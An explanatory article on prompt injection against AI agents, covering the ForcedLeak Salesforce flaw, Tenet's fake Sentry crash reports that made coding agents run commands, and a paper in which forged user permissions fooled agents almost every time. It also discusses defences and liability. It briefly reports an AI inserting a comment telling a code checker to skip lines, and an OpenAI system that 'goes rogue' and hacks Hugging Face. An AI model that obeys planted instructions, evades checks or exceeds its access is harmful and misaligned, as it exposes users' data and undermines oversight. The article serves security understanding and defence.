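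Noma reported the ForcedLeak flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to Paganini's *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (2025), Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and introduced its fix on 8 September, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses not on a trusted list. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce described this as a control on data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The fix therefore does not depend on the agent ignoring planted instructions.

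Letting the domain expire was an ordinary administrative lapse that could have happened to a company with no AI. Cluley's guest, Paul Ducklin, compared it to an older problem with SPF, a system in which companies list the domains they expect to send email from. He said many large companies' lists grew so long that nobody could vouch for every entry. He thought Salesforce would have done better to send everything through a single domain and watch it carefully.

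The agent treated text typed into a public form as a command, a failure specific to AI. Without an agent, the attacker's message would have sat in the database until a salesperson read it. If the expired domain had not been available, Agentforce would still have collected the email addresses, but the browser would have refused to request the image. The theft needed both failures and an agent with broad access, since the employee had asked about one lead and the agent could read every lead's address. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called it a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted text and a means of sending data out.

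On Smashing Security, Cluley warned businesses that AI agents often have "more power than sense" and may act on 42,000 characters of text that a human would question. He also told them to keep track of the domains on their trusted lists and make sure that none had expired. The second piece of advice is easier to follow, because a company can check a list of domains in an afternoon, but it would have blocked only this one route for leaking data.

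Other agents have similar weaknesses. Itay Ravia, head of the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's AI that his group had disclosed earlier in 2025. He called such flaws "endemic" to agents that look up documents to answer questions, and expected more of them in popular products. Security companies have a commercial reason to make such predictions, and SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for a product that protects AI agents. But Salesforce changed its software, which confirms that the flaw was real. Both news reports describe ForcedLeak as a researchers' demonstration, and neither names a company that lost data to it.

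## Is AI being deployed before it can be secured?

After explaining the Salesforce leak to listeners of Smashing Security in October 2025, Cluley remarked that "everyone and their dog seems to be rushing to bolt AI into everything". He gave no figures for how fast businesses were adopting AI, but his argument depends more on the claim that the systems they are adopting are not yet safe.

He made the case at greater length on Smashing Security on 4 June 2026, with Tanya Janca, who teaches secure coding. He repeated a question he had heard elsewhere about whether you would trust a pigeon that keeps tapping the right keys to move a file into a folder. Nobody knows how the pigeon does it, but it seems to work. Could you convince your boss to give it the job? Cluley thought companies should ask the same about AI, which he called a "demented, unreliable genius" that gets through work very quickly.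 He said companies are careful about whom they employ, and wondered why they would be so rash with a machine.

The pigeon test is a good warning against trusting something merely because it has worked so far. It is less helpful for understanding attacks, because an AI agent, unlike a pigeon, can follow instructions in an attacker's email. An agent may do months of ordinary work without a mistake and still follow the first malicious instruction it receives.

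Janca's own example involved no attacker. She and 59 others gave an AI the same security rules and asked it to write the same program. Fifty-nine got good results, but the sixtieth person's code leaked secrets, which the rules forbade, and contained a comment telling a code-checking tool to skip the next lines. One failure in 60 isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that telling an AI to write secure code doesn't guarantee that it will. A month later, Graham Cluley covered a more dramatic case for Bitdefender, in which an OpenAI system "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

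Cluley asked Janca whether businesses should stop giving agents privileged access altogether if nobody can fix prompt injection. Janca said she agreed, but then recommended giving agents fewer privileges rather than none. She blamed competition for the haste, saying companies would rather move fast and fail than arrive last, even though the failure might destroy them. Her evidence was a story about an unnamed chief executive who told all staff to write and release software, then told the security team not to get in the way. The story doesn't show how common such orders are.

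Two weeks later, in the episode about a hijacked coding assistant, Cluley went further and said that nobody should really be running AI agents without "the tightest guardrails imaginable", which he compared to the reins on a three-year-old at a theme park. Yet he had just described coding agents as "genuinely useful", and he has used AI to improve his own old programs. He also had some sympathy for developers who rush to adopt agents because they fear losing their jobs to something faster and cheaper. His position, that companies should keep agents under close control, is more moderate than his jokes suggest.

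### The booby-trapped bug report

The attack that prompted the remark about reins came from Tenet, a security company. Many software teams use Sentry, a service that collects a report whenever a program crashes. Visitors' browsers need to send these reports, so the address that receives them is public. Cluley compared it to a letterbox, because anyone can post something through it but only the team can take the letters out.

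This was only a nuisance when only people read the reports. Tenet posted fake reports containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the fault. When a developer asked a coding agent to help fix the unresolved errors, the agent read the advice and ran the command in it. The command ran with all the developer's access, including to cloud keys and database passwords.

Tenet found 2,400 organisations with exposed Sentry accounts and tried the attack on more than 100 of them. According to Cluley, it worked 85% of the time. Tenet's command checked whether certain sensitive files existed and reported that it had run, but it stole nothing. Cluley and his guest, Paul Ducklin, thought that even this went too far without the organisations' permission.

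The test is still better evidence of hasty adoption than most laboratory demonstrations, because the targeted businesses had chosen their own agents and decided what those agents could access. But the 85% figure comes from Tenet, which sells security, and it does not cover businesses that keep their agents away from Sentry.

Sentry replied the same day, saying the problem was "technically not defensible" at its end, and blocked the exact text Tenet had used. Cluley pointed out that the technique still worked with other text. He felt rather sorry for Sentry, which has to accept reports from anyone, and thought the agents should have been more suspicious.

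### Why programmers could fix databases

On 4 June Cluley compared prompt injection to SQL injection, as he had when discussing the calendar attacks, and asked why nobody had properly solved a problem that was 25 or 30 years old. Programmers do know how to prevent SQL injection, but they sometimes forget to do it.

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting a visitor's words into it, as in "find the customer called '...'". Janca's example of what can go wrong was the surname O'Malley. The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and tries to read "Malley" as part of the command. An attacker can do this deliberately by typing a quotation mark followed by a command of their own.

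A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the order and the name apart. The program sends the order with a blank where the name should go, and the database interprets the order. The program supplies the name separately, and the database uses it only to fill the blank, so nothing in the name can change the order.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls comparing the two attacks dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. A database handles instructions separately from data, but a language model has no separate place for data where a developer could safely put an email.

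David C prefers to describe a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with broad access that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C argues that they can only reduce the risk with a model, and that a business that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may need to do the job without one.

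The history of SQL injection nevertheless supports Cluley's worry about haste. David C says these attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that AI will follow the same pattern.

### The "unfixable" paper

Janca took her claim that prompt injection "might be forever" from a paper she credited to Cornell University but didn't name. The best match is Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), published a few weeks before the episode. Its authors work in Tübingen and at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Janca probably credited Cornell by mistake because arXiv, the public repository for research papers, showed Cornell's name and logo on its web pages at the time. The name and logo also appear above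 *LivePI* (2026), by Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, another paper on prompt injection from the same month.

Janca explained the problem as a model's inability to tell instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider that description too narrow. They give the example of someone who emails an agent to ask for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email need not contain a hidden instruction. The agent would still have to decide whether the approval is real, even if it could separate instructions from data perfectly.

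Their proof imagines two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every check it can. In one, the approval is genuine. In the other, an attacker has invented it. Because the agent sees the same thing both times, it must pay with the same probability, *p*:

chance of paying the attacker = *p*

chance of refusing a genuine request = 1 − *p*

When forged requests look just like genuine ones, the share of forgeries an agent falls for and the share of genuine requests it refuses always add up to 1. An agent that falls for only 5% of the forgeries must therefore refuse 95% of the genuine requests.

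The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to cases the agent cannot tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't establish whether a given system will encounter such cases. An agent that can ask its user or look up the approval in company records may avoid the trade-off. But each check covers only some claims, so the researchers expect a fully autonomous agent always to face it.

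People face this problem too. An accounts clerk who receives a forged approval may be unable to recognise it from the email alone, so a careful company has the clerk telephone the head of department. To guard against criminals who pose as IT staff, Andrea Sivieri of the sponsor CoreView, another guest in Janca's episode, similarly advised never approving a request in the chat window where it arrived. The paper gives a strong reason to build such checks into agents, but not to abandon agents.

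The paper's experiments are more worrying than its proof. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 control of an email assistant whose user had asked it only to read messages. Emails that simply claimed the assistant had permission to reply worked less than 1% of the time. They then had another copy of the model rewrite the emails, with up to 15 attempts in each of three runs. The attacking copy, which knew the assistant's standing instructions, succeeded in 96.7% of 150 cases. Its most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63% of the time on GPT-5.4, 89% on GPT-5.2 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

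Attackers gained little in this test, since a successful attack only made the assistant send a reply that its user hadn't authorised. Nothing outside the model checked the message first. All four models now have successors, so the exact rates are out of date. The jump from under 1% to almost 97% on one model is likely to remain relevant, because it shows how much a low success rate can depend on attackers giving up early.

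Defences designed to recognise attacks did badly. Two of Meta's filters were little better than chance at identifying the emails that claimed authority. An open model trained to resist prompt injection sent unauthorised replies to 88% of those emails, compared with 54% for the same model without that training.

A plain instruction from the user did much better in another test, where a colleague's email combined an authorised task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said beforehand that external messages needed approval, both rates fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's fell from 65% to 12%. Such an instruction is a good precaution against confusion, but it is unproven against a determined attacker because nobody in the test was trying to deceive the agents.

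### Limiting what an agent can do

Even if no training can guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction, developers can limit the harm it does by following one. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating a model's output as "proposals rather than commands". Ordinary software, with fixed rules that an email can't change, checks each proposal before carrying it out. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to the outsider's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the company's tools than the stranger has.

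A list of precautions for coding agents on Willison's blog (2026) recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox (a closed-off environment on the computer), restricting their network connections, and keeping passwords and cloud keys out of their reach. With these limits in place during Tenet's attack, the fake bug report would still have led the agent to run the command, but the command would have found no keys to steal and, with tight enough network rules, would have had no way to send any out. The agent could still have added a harmful "fix" to the company's software, a danger that Ducklin raised, so someone would have to review the code before release.

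CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds the separation into the whole system. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only extract details such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks where each detail came from, so it can refuse to send a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's email.

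CaMeL is the nearest equivalent to a parameterised query, because untrusted text can fill blanks in the plan but can't rewrite it. The travel refund example shows its drawback. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that if strict isolation stops an agent from relying on outside text, the agent will also ignore a genuine approval. CaMeL suits jobs where the user can say in advance what should happen, but many businesses want agents for jobs where the user can't.

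On Smashing Security, Janca listed several of these defences and raised two practical objections. The first was cost, because many protective layers use extra tokens, the pieces of text by which AI companies measure use. She thought most customers were paying $20 or $40 a month for $1,500 to $2,000 worth of AI, and that companies would eventually stop allowing this. The second was that reviewers get tired. She asked Cluley to imagine checking five billion requests a day, nearly all harmless and all looking the same, and he replied that anyone given that job would build an AI to do it.

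Both objections are fair, but they apply mainly to using more AI to check AI and to asking people to approve everything. Least privilege need not use extra tokens, as Janca acknowledged, and a fixed rule in ordinary software doesn't use them either. She also supported human approval for the most important actions. *Agent Operating Systems* similarly reserves approval for actions with serious consequences, and adds that each approval should expire and cover a limited task.

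It is hard to measure how much protection all this gives in practice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, found that existing defences reduce the risk but are not a general solution. The studies it covers use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so comparing their attack rates does not show which defence is better.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI does not promise a complete cure either. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* describes guidance from March in which OpenAI treats the attacks as increasingly like social engineering, the deception of people. The Decoder complained that this comparison shifts responsibility to users, who cannot repair the model. The comparison works for a forged approval, which could also fool a person. It is weaker on scale, because a fraudster usually has to deceive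 employees one at a time, while an email that fools one copy of a model may fool thousands of others.

Users already do some of the work of keeping AI agents secure. When OpenAI launched its AI browser, Atlas, Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be expecting people to watch everything the agent did. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, published a fuller explanation of the defences the next day.

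The research firm Gartner recommended the blunter remedy of blocking AI browsers. Cluley covered its advice for Fortra in December 2025 under the headline *Gartner tells businesses to block AI browsers now*. A ban is practical for a browser because staff can go back to an ordinary one, but it is harder to apply to an agent inside software that a company already depends on, as Salesforce's customers do.

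### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

Cluley also asked Janca whether the developer, the vendor or the company that connected an agent to its network is liable when somebody hijacks it. He thought nobody had worked this out. Janca expected liability to make companies more careful once something had gone wrong, especially if managers had dismissed concerns raised by their own security staff.

By November 2026 some American banks had decided not to pay for losses caused by customers' AI agents. Cluley (2026), in *How AI agents are spooking the banks*, summed up Bank of America's message as a plea to stop giving banking passwords to AI assistants and a warning that an assistant's mistakes were the customer's problem. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reported that other major banks were also telling customers they would be responsible if an agent made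 a mistake or was hacked.

The banks' position discourages people from handing over their passwords, which is sensible while agents remain so easy to deceive. But it leaves open whether a customer could recover the money from the agent's developer. If not, the customer, who could have refused to use the agent but could not have inspected or fixed it, will bear the loss, and the developer will have less reason to slow down.
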